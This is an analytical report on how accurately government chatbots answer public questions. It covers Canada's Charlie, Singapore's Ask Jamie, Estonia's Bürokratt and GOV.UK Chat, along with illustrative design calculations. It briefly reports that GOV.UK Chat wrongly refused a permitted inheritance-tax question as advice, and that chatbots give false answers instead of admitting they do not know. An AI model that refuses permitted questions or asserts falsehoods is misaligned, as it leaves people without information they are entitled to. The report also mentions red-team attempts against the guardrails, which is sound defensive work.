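Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers some of them, though its questions are not about government services. Its "hallucination rate" is unusual in counting only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those to which the model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In June 2026, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) relayed the firm's rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. By November,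 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026).

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a false answer instead of declining. News reports tend to misstate it as "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". If two models each get 50 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 86% means 43 false answers and a rate of 4.2% means about two. The June and November figures come from different sets of questions, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy. The new questions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The firm's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding false answers, so developers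 who want a high ranking have some reason to train their models to decline.

### Chatbots that search the web

Most people who ask a chatbot about government today use one that can look things up. Voting rules make a good test because, like benefit rules, they vary by place, change often and have deadlines. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked the free versions of six chatbots, with web search switched on, about voting in ten US states. They first wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the responses, and seven analysts made the final judgement.

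In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were otherwise false. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers conclude that 12% of responses could seriously mislead a voter, but the true figure is probably higher, because they class a response as incomplete when its core is correct but following it could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. For a public body, such omissions are also errors, so the relevant failure rate is 29%, the share of responses that were not accurate and complete.

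GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four chatbots between 61% and 66%. In the recall test, GPT-5.5 gave a false answer to 86% of the questions it could not get right, so a model that does poorly from memory may still suit a service that supplies it with documents. The number and type of sources that a chatbot cited had no clear connection with its accuracy.

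Every chatbot did worse in Spanish. Only 55% of Spanish responses were accurate and complete, and most of the 16-point drop came from responses that left out conditions and exceptions. A council that tests its service only in English could miss the drop.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so average accuracy nationwide may be higher. They also asked each question only once, and they reached five of the six chatbots through developer connections, which may lack the public versions' safeguards. Differences of a few points between models mean little.

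Other tests of the same subject found very different error rates. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US nonprofit States United, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers in autumn 2025. In early 2026 it found none in 402 responses. That is real progress, but Google had begun to replace many of its written election summaries with lists of links, which are unlikely to contain false statements. ChatGPT also left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

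Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Its questions also covered news and broader public affairs. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) gave six chatbots the harder task of listing every race and candidate for addresses across the United States. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district. For one Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that was not taking place.

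With published rates this far apart, a buyer cannot borrow one and apply it to housing benefit.

Search can also lead a chatbot to the wrong official page. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, describe an example from their work at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone searches Google for the cost of setting up a charity, and the AI-written summary gives £13 online or £40 by post. Since 1 February 2026 the fee to incorporate a company has been £100 online or £124 by post, as the main guidance stated. The summary had drawn on a neglected, outdated gov.uk page that happened to mention charities, so restricting the search to gov.uk would not have prevented the error.

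### Staff on the telephone

The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, an October 2025 audit, gives reason to question whether trained staff do better. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the national tax agency and asked general questions that did not concern any taxpayer's account.

| Subject of the call | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
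|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

If the auditors divided the calls evenly among the three subjects, the 17% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even at the top of that range, staff would have answered more than seven in ten questions about individual taxes incorrectly. Staff, like chatbots, also make errors of omission. At least 23% of their answers about benefits were accurate but incomplete.

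Staff were much more accurate when they had a caller's file in front of them. Hogan (2025) reports this in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, her opening statement to a parliamentary committee as Auditor General, based on her office's check of recorded conversations about specific accounts. The low scores therefore apply to general enquiries, which are also the questions a public chatbot without access to personal records would receive.

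The scores also don't establish how well telephone staff perform elsewhere, and a better-run office might do far better. At the Canadian agency, accuracy accounted for less than 9% of an agent's performance evaluation, and Hogan told the committee that staff lacked adequate tools.

Staff can also be hard to reach by phone. The agency received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year, and just over 10 million reached an agent. When the auditors called, they waited 33 minutes on average to reach someone. For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no answer that day.

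### Charlie, before and after the change

In a small test from the same audit, the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions accurately, while other publicly available AI chatbots answered five of six. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, one committee member asked how a specialised government tool could be worse than one available to everybody. Hogan answered that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it had trouble with questions about business taxes.

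The auditors had tested the old Charlie. The agency launched it in February 2020, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), and it appeared on 13 of the agency's web pages. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as a rule-based chatbot that replied from predetermined scripts rather than composing its own text. Charlie was therefore similar to the intent-based design, and its trouble with business tax is typical of how that design handles questions nobody has scripted. The score of two in six does not separate unhelpful replies from false ones.

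Six questions are too few to support the headline on Unpublished's article, which calls Charlie "wrong most of the time". If the questions were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, two right answers out of six would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, and five out of six with anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. If two equally accurate chatbots each answered six questions and got seven right between them, their scores would differ by three or more about 24% of the time by chance.

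The choice of questions also matters. If three of the six concerned business taxes, Charlie may have answered two of the three within its own field. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), an earlier internal test found that Charlie met a 70% accuracy threshold. A chatbot that was right exactly 70% of the time would get two or fewer out of six about 7% of the time, and more often if some questions lay outside its content. The audit is good evidence that Charlie's coverage was too narrow, but weak evidence about scripted chatbots in general or how much better the public ones were.

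By the time of the hearing, the Canada Revenue Agency was already preparing a replacement, a generative chatbot that composes its answers with a language model. In its briefing for the committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency announced that the number of its web pages the chatbot draws on would rise from 6,000 to more than 18,000 by early November. According to iPhone in Canada, the agency reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, but said it could not confirm that figure in real use without reviewing every interaction.

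It could review a random sample of 400 conversations instead of all of them, which would estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about three points. The estimate would be useful because people had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions by December 2025, or roughly three million a year. At that rate, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would give about 300,000 inaccurate answers a year.

The 90% figure may be an enormous improvement on the 17% for staff on individual taxes, but it comes from the agency's own test. New York's technology office also produced its own figure, of more than 95%, before auditors recalculated it. In a fair comparison, the staff, the new chatbot and a public chatbot would answer the same questions, and the same people would mark every answer for accuracy and completeness. Telephoning the staff would be feasible. The auditors' 167 calls averaged 50 minutes each,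 including waiting, for a total of about 140 hours, or less than four weeks of one person's working time.

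## Building a chatbot from predefined intents

A council that wanted a chatbot like the old Charlie would put more effort into writing than into software. Its staff would decide which questions the chatbot can answer, collect the ways people ask them, and write every answer before launch. Suppose Northshire builds one that covers its whole website, including the Home Heating Grant. The figures for Northshire are again illustrative.

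### Choosing the intents

Staff start with records of what people ask, such as call notes, emails and website searches. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech (2019), traces its chatbot, Ask Jamie, to a survey in which about half of the queries to government agencies were general enquiries with fairly standard answers.

Northshire's staff sort 1,000 logged questions by the answer each one needs. They merge kinds of question that need the same answer and split any kind that needs two different answers.

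| Kinds of question | Number of kinds | Logged questions | Average per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 20 | 600 | 30 |
| Less common | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| Rare | 150 | 200 | 1.3 |

The first 20 intents cover 60% of the questions in the log, and the next 40 cover another 20%. Covering the remaining 20% would take 150 more intents, so Northshire stops at 60.

Even 210 answers would not cover every question. Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed also works for a call log. If 120 of the 1,000 logged questions are each the only one of its kind, about 12% (120/1,000) of next month's questions will be of kinds that the log does not contain.

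### Training the classifier

For each intent, staff list examples of how people ask. For heating grant eligibility, these might include "do I qualify for help with heating", "can we get the heating money" and "heating grant how much can you earn". The log supplies about 30 examples for each common intent but only five for each less common one. Staff have to make up the rest, and their versions are likely to be tidier than what the public types.

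A developer uses the examples to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort text into categories. When a new question arrives, the classifier computes a score s for every intent and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only three intents, a question might score 2.0 for eligibility, 1.0 for how to apply and 0.5 for payment dates. The shares are then 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and eligibility is the best match.

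A share of 0.63 does not mean the match has a 63% chance of being right. Staff can find out how often such matches are right only by checking a sample. The shares add up to 1 across the intents the program knows, so a question about something else can still produce a high share for one of them by accident. Builders reduce this risk by adding a "none of these" category and training it on questions the chatbot should not answer.

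### Setting the confidence threshold

The confidence threshold is the lowest share at which the chatbot displays an answer. At a threshold of 0.6, the chatbot answers the question above with the eligibility text, but at 0.7 it displays a fallback message instead.

To see what the threshold does, Northshire tests the classifier on 1,000 new questions about council services. Staff first mark by hand which intent, if any, each question belongs to. Of these questions, 800 match an intent and 200 match none, the same proportions as in the log.

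| Threshold | Right text | Wrong text, though an intent exists | Wrong text, no intent exists | No answer | Share of displayed texts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 690 | 45 | 90 | 175 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 620 | 20 | 35 | 325 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 5 | 8 | 537 | 3% |

Without a threshold, 280 people get the wrong text. More example phrasings could help 80 of them, but the chatbot has no correct text for the other 200.

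Raising the threshold always removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, and the proportion of right answers lost grows as the threshold rises. A threshold of 0.5 removes 145 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes only 42 more wrong answers but another 170 right ones, about four for every wrong answer removed. That trade-off may be acceptable for questions about benefits but not for questions about bin collection.

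A buyer who hears that a chatbot is "92% accurate" should ask how many questions it answers. At a threshold of 0.7, 92% of the texts that Northshire's chatbot displays are right, but only 62% of people who ask a question get the right text.

### Details, approved answers and handover

Some answers depend on a detail in the question, such as a place, a date or a sum of money. Software can find these details with simple patterns, such as a pound sign followed by digits, or with a second trained model. If a detail is missing, the chatbot can ask for it. Ask Jamie's builders could train it to ask follow-up questions when an answer had several versions, according to Malay Mail (2021).

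Once the heating grant chatbot has a user's income, it could show one text to people below the limit and another to people above it. But each extra detail multiplies the number of texts that staff must approve. Two income cases and three savings cases (below the limit, above it, not stated) make six combinations. The software can also misread a detail. Someone who types "£2,000 a month" earns £24,000 a year, but a program that treats the figure as yearly income will show the text for people below the limit.

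The staff responsible for each policy write and approve the chatbot's answers about it. Every answer needs a named owner, a link to the official page and a date for its next review. It should also begin by naming its subject, for example "This is about who can get the Home Heating Grant", so that someone who asked about something else can spot the mistake.

When no intent reaches the threshold, the chatbot can offer the two or three nearest subjects as buttons, invite the person to rephrase, or pass the conversation to staff. GovTech's chatbot hands over through a form or live chat, and the officer who takes over receives the conversation so far. A higher threshold leaves more questions for staff. If each handover takes six minutes, the 325 questions unanswered at a threshold of 0.7 would take 32.5 hours, and the 537 unanswered at 0.9 would take almost 54.

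### What pre-written answers guarantee

If the software works as designed, citizens receive only sentences that staff have approved. For template answers, staff approve the wording and the rule for filling in the blanks, but they do not see each sum or date the program inserts.

The program therefore cannot invent a rule. An auditor can read all 60 answers in an afternoon, but could never read everything an LLM might write. If the council keeps dated copies of the answers, a resident who relied on one can later show what it was, even without a screenshot.

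An approved text can still mislead if it answers a different question. Suppose a resident asks, "Will I still get the heating grant if I move to Southshire?" and the classifier picks the intent "change of address". The approved text explains how to update an address online. Every sentence is true, but the resident may well conclude that the grant will continue.

Approval also does not keep a text up to date. Suppose that 60 of the 620 people who got the right text at a threshold of 0.7 had asked about the heating grant's income limit, and that nobody updated that text after 1 April. The number of people who got a wrong answer would rise from 55 to 115, or 17% of those who got any answer. A higher threshold would do little to prevent these errors, because a plainly worded question matches its intent well even if the answer is out of date.

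Rare questions have no prewritten answer, and compound questions need more than one. GovTech advised users of Ask Jamie to ask separately how to appeal a traffic fine and on what grounds. It also advised them to leave out the background, because the chatbot searched for keywords. This advice suits the software, but the background often decides the answer to a citizen's question. For example, a household with an income of £19,200, savings of £14,000 and a lodger needs an answer that takes account of all three.

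### Ask Jamie's wrong answers

On 4 October 2021, Singapore's health ministry disabled Ask Jamie on its website after screenshots of the chatbot's replies to COVID-19 questions spread online. According to Malay Mail, a user whose daughter had tested positive asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended condoms or abstinence throughout a partner's pregnancy. When asked where to get an antigen rapid test, it replied with text on where to get the polio vaccine. How (2021) reported in *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* that one exchange received about 3,200 upvotes on Reddit. Similar screenshots circulated on WhatsApp.

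The ministry called the replies "misaligned" and promised a thorough check, but did not give a cause in its statement. Both texts look like sound answers to other questions. Staff probably wrote the condom advice for questions about Zika, a virus that can harm an unborn child. The classifier may have picked the wrong intents, for example by giving too much weight to "where can I get". Or an update may have broken the link between the intents and their texts, so that the program matched each question to the right intent but displayed the wrong text. A higher threshold would help only if the classifier was at fault. Staff can catch a broken link by running a fixed list of questions after every update and checking that each one still brings up the right text.

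The replies were so obviously wrong that they probably misled few people, and the ministry soon learned of them. People would probably not have shared screenshots of a subtler error, such as the isolation rules for the wrong age group. Around 70 government websites had used Ask Jamie, but each agency had its own version, so the damage was limited to one site and the other versions kept running.

New subjects are difficult for this design because there are no past questions to learn from. For its separate COVID-19 chatbots, Singapore's government combined past enquiries with frequently asked questions that the communications ministry prescribed, according to GovTech.

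Ask Jamie's failure became public because it was funny, so it does not show how often such chatbots pick the wrong text. *6 tips for building a genuinely helpful chatbot* (2022), a post on the UK government's design blog, reports that the digital assistant of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had handled more than 3 million queries by June 2022. HMRC built it to answer simple questions quickly at any hour, alongside its telephone and webchat services, although few people said they would choose a chatbot over other channels. Like the totals for Emma and Charlie, the HMRC figure is the number of questions asked, not the number answered correctly. It would be consistent with an error rate of 1%, or about 30,000 wrong answers, and with one of 10%, or about 300,000.

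### Bürokratt's move to language models

Estonia's government published its vision for Bürokratt in February 2020, according to *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. It wanted a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites so that people would not need to know which office to ask. Many did not know, and Tech for Good's *Virtual assistants are the future of public services* reports that the police and border guard had to redirect more than 42,000 applications a year. It also reports an early expectation that chatbots could learn to answer 90% of clients' questions. The first version of Bürokratt opened to the public in 2022.

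In *Is AI the answer for more better government services?*, a BBC News report, Garcia (2024) presented Bürokratt as an alternative to LLMs. Bürokratt's software broke a request into small segments, picked out keywords and inferred what the person wanted. Garcia wrote that such systems "are unlikely to give wrong or misleading answers".

That judgement was the reporter's, and the experts in the article made narrower points. Kai Kallas, of Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), which develops Bürokratt, said staff took over when the chatbot could not answer. Colin van Noordt, who researches AI in government, said some early chatbots offered greater control and transparency, which do not guarantee accuracy. Garcia also asked a Portuguese government chatbot that used GPT-4 a hard question about company law, and got a reply apologising for not having the information. The article reports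 no such test of Bürokratt.

People close to the project were less confident. For the master's thesis *Barriers and Enablers of Implementing AI Enabled E-Government Services*, Ruiz (2025) interviewed eight people, four of them from the Bürokratt team. A former government chief technology officer recalled that chatbots in general were "really difficult to train to not make mistakes". The team had too few example phrasings for the chatbot to recognise the intents, which is the problem Northshire has with its 40 less common ones. The team gave new agencies a starter pack of intents on shared topics. But it had also assumed that agencies would be keen to train their own chatbots, which the head of development called "very wrong" because the training took so many hours of staff time.

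The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) put the cost of developing Bürokratt at more than €6 million. Ten public bodies were using it by then, and the auditors attributed the quality of its answers largely to how much work each body put into training it. Hosting cost each institution about €150 a month, according to Apolitical, an online network for public servants. If staff time cost €20 an hour, for example, more than 90 hours of work a year on phrasings and answers would cost an agency more than hosting.

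LLMs became an alternative to predefined intents once they could handle Estonian. The head of development told Ruiz that the models' Estonian had not been good enough to use a year earlier. RIA's entry for the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024), a disclosure form for public-sector algorithms, already described a RAG system in which an LLM composes answers from files. Liutkevičius, an Estonian official, reported in the slide presentation *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides* (2025) that by September 2025 the new version was live on one institution's website and more than ten others were testing it. Apolitical identifies the first site as id.ee, RIA's own service for electronic identity.

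Each institution now chooses the sources and the LLM writes the answers, so staff no longer have to prepare questions and answers by hand, but they do have to collect and tidy the sources. The bachelor's thesis *Collection and processing of public sector data for a large language model* describes software that does part of this work by gathering pages from public bodies' websites, leaving out news and other unhelpful material, and putting the rest into a usable format.

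It is much harder to tell whether the answers improved. According to Apolitical's AI-assisted case study, RIA reports better answers with less upkeep, but few outcome figures are public. Liutkevičius describes the feedback as very good. Bürokratt was running in 22 public-sector service environments by March 2026. The project monitors how many questions receive correct answers, according to the OECD entry, but the entry doesn't give the number.

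Liutkevičius also says the new version avoids hallucinations because it answers only from institutions' data. RIA was more cautious in its disclosure form. It rated the likelihood of wrong information as medium and the direct effect on people's rights as low, partly because they can ask for a member of staff. It named outdated data as one cause of wrong information, so the old income limit could lead to a wrong answer in either version.

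The *Report of the Testing the Public ADM Systems in Estonia* (2025), by the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia, lists inaccurate, outdated or biased information and unequal treatment of users among the risks of the foreign ministry's Bürokratt, which was then still in testing. The office was trying out a method for managing risk and did not measure how often these problems occurred. In *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*, França (2026) examined public documents about Bürokratt and found that they mostly presented citizens as users and beneficiaries, and much less as people who could contest or influence the system. Users can rate a conversation and leave a comment, but this feedback does not help someone who has already missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

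In December 2025, Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* still quoted the BBC's statement that Estonia's chatbots did not use LLMs. A buyer who cites Estonia in favour of intents is therefore relying on a design that Bürokratt's own developers are replacing. The replacement is good evidence that busy agencies will not maintain hand-written answers, but it does not prove that LLMs are more accurate. RIA would have to publish error rates for both versions to show which one misleads fewer people.

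Classification also remains part of Bürokratt. Thian's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* describes plans for a central classifier to manage handovers between different agencies' chatbots. It would choose an agency instead of a paragraph, and a wrong choice could send a pension question to the tax office.

### Using a language model only to recognise the intent

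A builder can also use an LLM to recognise the intent and still display only approved text. The software sends the model the resident's question and a list of the 60 intents, each with a short description, and instructs it to return the code of one intent, or "none". If the code is on the list, the software displays the matching text. If the model returns anything else, such as a sentence of its own, the software discards it and displays the fallback message, so the resident never sees text that the model wrote.

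This eases the shortage of examples, because a description of each intent can replace dozens of sample phrasings. A resident might write, "Boiler's packed in and money's tight, is there any help going?" An LLM may well connect this message with the Home Heating Grant, even though it contains neither "heating" nor "grant". The builder can also let the model return two codes for a compound question so that the chatbot can display both texts.

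The builder still needs a threshold. It can be based on the probability that the model assigns to the code it returns. The builder can also ask the model three times and display a text only if all three codes agree, much as Kalai and colleagues had models answer factual questions twice. Stricter settings again mean fewer wrong texts and more unanswered questions.

The design also limits what a hostile user can do. Someone who instructs the model to write something embarrassing can at worst get an approved text that does not fit the question. The risk is greater if an intent starts a transaction or fetches a personal record, so such intents should require a separate identity check.

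An LLM that picks the wrong code causes the same harm as an older classifier that picks the wrong intent. Staff still have to write and review all 60 answers, so the design removes only part of the work that Estonian agencies were reluctant to do. Each question now incurs a model fee, and any personal details in it may go to an outside supplier. GOV.UK Chat also sorts questions before answering them, but uses a model to write most of its answers as well.

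Northshire can test whether the change is worthwhile, because it already has 1,000 questions with the right intent marked. It should run both classifiers on them, adjust the settings until both answer the same number of questions, and count the wrong texts each one returns.

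## Building a chatbot that answers only from official sources

Northshire's staff already write and update the council's web pages. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model would compose its answers from those pages, so nobody would need to maintain a second set of 60 texts, and residents could get replies to questions that nobody foresaw. However, the council could no longer guarantee that a member of staff had approved every sentence.

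GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented example. Its team built the first prototype in July 2023 (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The 2024 version ran on OpenAI's models (Government Digital Service, *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024), and the current one runs on Anthropic's Claude.

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains UK tax to people who cannot afford an adviser, tested the chatbot with a pensioner's question. The question mentioned a pension of £33,000 and continued, "do I need to give you back my heating payment?" This is the Winter Fuel Payment, which helps pensioners with heating bills and which the government takes back from anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000. LITRG published the exchange in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The steps below are real, but the headings and search scores are illustrative.

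### Preparing the pages

*GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, reports that the GOV.UK website has more than 700,000 pages, of which the chatbot's software keeps about 100,000. Before anyone asks a question, the software checks each document's metadata (labels such as its type and date) and removes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or that do not suit a chatbot. This helps keep private details and obsolete material out of the answers.

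The filter also limits what the chatbot can answer. HMRC's manuals, which explain in detail how tax officials interpret the law, are not among the sources, according to the tax publisher Ross Martin. If a full answer depends on a manual, the chatbot can give a partial answer at best.

Next, the software splits the 100,000 pages into about 700,000 sections, or chunks. Short chunks make the search more precise, but a chunk can lose its meaning when separated from its page. For example, "The limit is £35,000" could refer to income, savings or the price of a car. GOV.UK Chat therefore splits pages at their headings and stores each chunk with the headings above it and a description of the page. The sentence about the limit might be stored with the headings "Winter Fuel Payment" and "If you have to pay it back", so the model is less likely to apply the figure to another scheme.

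Splitting a document at its headings does not help when a rule and its exception are in different sections. If the £35,000 limit is in one section and the explanation of what counts as income is in another, they become two chunks, and the search may return only one.

A second model, Amazon's Titan, then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index. The chatbot can therefore use a new income limit without anyone retraining the language model, but it will pick up a mistake on the page just as fast.

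### Sorting the question

When the pensioner's question arrives, the software first looks for patterns that suggest personal data. A run of 16 digits is probably a bank card number, and text with an @ in the middle is probably an email address. If the software finds such a pattern, it rejects the question, which keeps the details out of the logs, and tells the user why it was rejected. The £33,000 in the pensioner's question passes this check. A guardrail also blocks attempts to trick the model into writing something harmful.

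The language model then sorts the question. Developers give it a fixed list of responses, each with a description, and it picks one. "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. The list also covers requests for advice, which the service declines, and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. A later version added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests.

This router is an intent layer inside a grounded system. It is similar to Northshire's option of using a language model only to recognise intents, but has far fewer categories. Most categories lead to a limited response, such as a greeting or a refusal, and one lets the model write its own answer from official pages. The router prevents the model from searching tax guidance in response to a greeting, or from recommending a pension.

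Like any classifier, the router can also pick the wrong category. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot replied that it could not give advice. On her third attempt, she was told instead that the response did not meet content guidelines and might be unclear or misleading, or might be professional advice. The early refusals seem to have come from the router, and the later message from a check on a finished answer. GOV.UK has guidance on tax-free gifts, so the chatbot could have explained the rules without recommending anything.

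The pensioner's question, "Do I need to give you back my heating payment?", is close to the same line because it calls for a ruling on one person's case, but the chatbot treated it as one it could answer.

### Finding the right passages

The software converts the question into a vector too, and looks for the chunks closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

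$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Because the vectors reflect meaning, the search can connect "heating payment" with "Winter Fuel Payment" even though the phrases share only one word.

A passage can match a question closely and still give rules that no longer apply. In the winter of 2024–25, only pensioners on certain benefits received the Winter Fuel Payment. A page about that winter would match a pensioner's question about the payment as well as the current page does, and could lead the model to answer that the pensioner should never have had the money.

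The team therefore reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that current and relevant guidance moves up the list. It has not published the weights, but multiplying them by the similarity scores would work like this:

| Chunk | Similarity | Weight for type and date | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for winter 2024–25 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Current guidance: who has to pay it back | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
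| Current guidance: Cold Weather Payment | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Current guidance: what counts as income | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

Re-ranking moves the old rules from first place to last. But if the software passes only the top two chunks to the model, the model gets a passage about a different payment and not the one that explains income. Passing three chunks would solve the problem here, though it would also give the model more irrelevant text.

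The team has also experimented with hybrid search, which matches both meaning and exact words and can help when someone types the name of a form. In another experiment, a model processed the question and each passage together to score the pair. The Government Digital Service still describes retrieval as under active development.

### Writing and checking the answer

The software now sends the question and the chosen chunks to Claude. It puts each chunk in a JSON record, with separate fields for the text, its headings and the page description, so that the model can distinguish one passage from the next. The instructions require the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. Nothing enforces the second instruction, because the model needs its training to write at all.

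The model's reply is also in a structured format and lists the sources the model used. The software can turn these references into links, so the model doesn't have to write web addresses, which it might invent. A working link shows that the page exists, but not that it supports the sentence above the link.

When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot is supposed to give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance, which should make it less likely to invent the rest. It also uses earlier messages as context, so people can ask follow-up questions. The official guide *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear the conversation before changing the subject, because this makes answers more accurate.

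Before the pensioner sees the answer, another call to a language model checks it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers added this check because they did not believe that rewriting the chatbot's instructions could fix the problems colleagues had found when trying to make it misbehave. They considered using a single call for all the rules or a separate call for each, which is more flexible but slower and more expensive.

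The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists examples of what the guardrails check for, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. DSIT's record adds tone and quality to these checks. A polite, well-written answer that misstates a tax rule could pass them all.

The chatbot's answer to the pensioner began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Further down, it suggested checking whether her income was over the threshold and linked to the right page. LITRG points out that the "No" is correct only if she has no other income. If she also earned £3,000 from renting out a room, with no relief to set against it, her taxable income would be £36,000 and she would have to repay the money. The search had found the right subject, but the model put its conclusion before the condition, and many people will stop reading after the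 first line.

### What the pilots measured

The team tested GOV.UK Chat with more than 10,000 people, who asked over 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. The first began in November 2024 and put the chatbot on selected business pages of the website. The second put it in the GOV.UK app for four weeks. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the app pilot to October 2025.

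| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. The team reports that "inaccurate" answers often covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% are not all inventions. The published results do not separate harmless omissions, such as a missing courtesy, from serious ones, such as a missing savings limit.

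The rise also does not show how much grounding contributed. Between the first benchmark and the last, the team rebuilt the search, rewrote the instructions and changed the supplier of the language model. It attributes the rise to both its own data scientists and better models. To isolate the effect of grounding, the team would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the GOV.UK passages.

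After the app pilot, once the team had added clarifying questions, the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Newer models were more accurate but slower, and the team chose accuracy. Many commercial chatbots feel faster because they display each word as the model produces it. GOV.UK Chat cannot do this without a redesign, because its final check must run on the complete answer before anyone sees it. In a test with 144 people, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster replies.

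The opinion figures from the app survey are imprecise because only 45 people responded. Of these, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, which fits counts of 33 and 29, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The figures for the prototype in the 2023 test were similar, at nearly 70% and just under 65%, so the results don't show that better answers made people happier.

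Users also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an improper reply, and the guardrails stopped all of them. If those attempts were typical, this result is consistent with up to about 0.6% of such attempts succeeding, though more skilled attackers might do better.

### What happened after the release

The government added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and that it was performing as well as in the recent pilot. At the pilot's error rate, that implies roughly 1,300 inaccurate answers in seven weeks if all those questions were in scope. The audience could grow a great deal, since *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users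 in May.

In August the team still called the tool experimental. New users see three screens before they start, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from government, and that the designers did not want to overstate what it could do.

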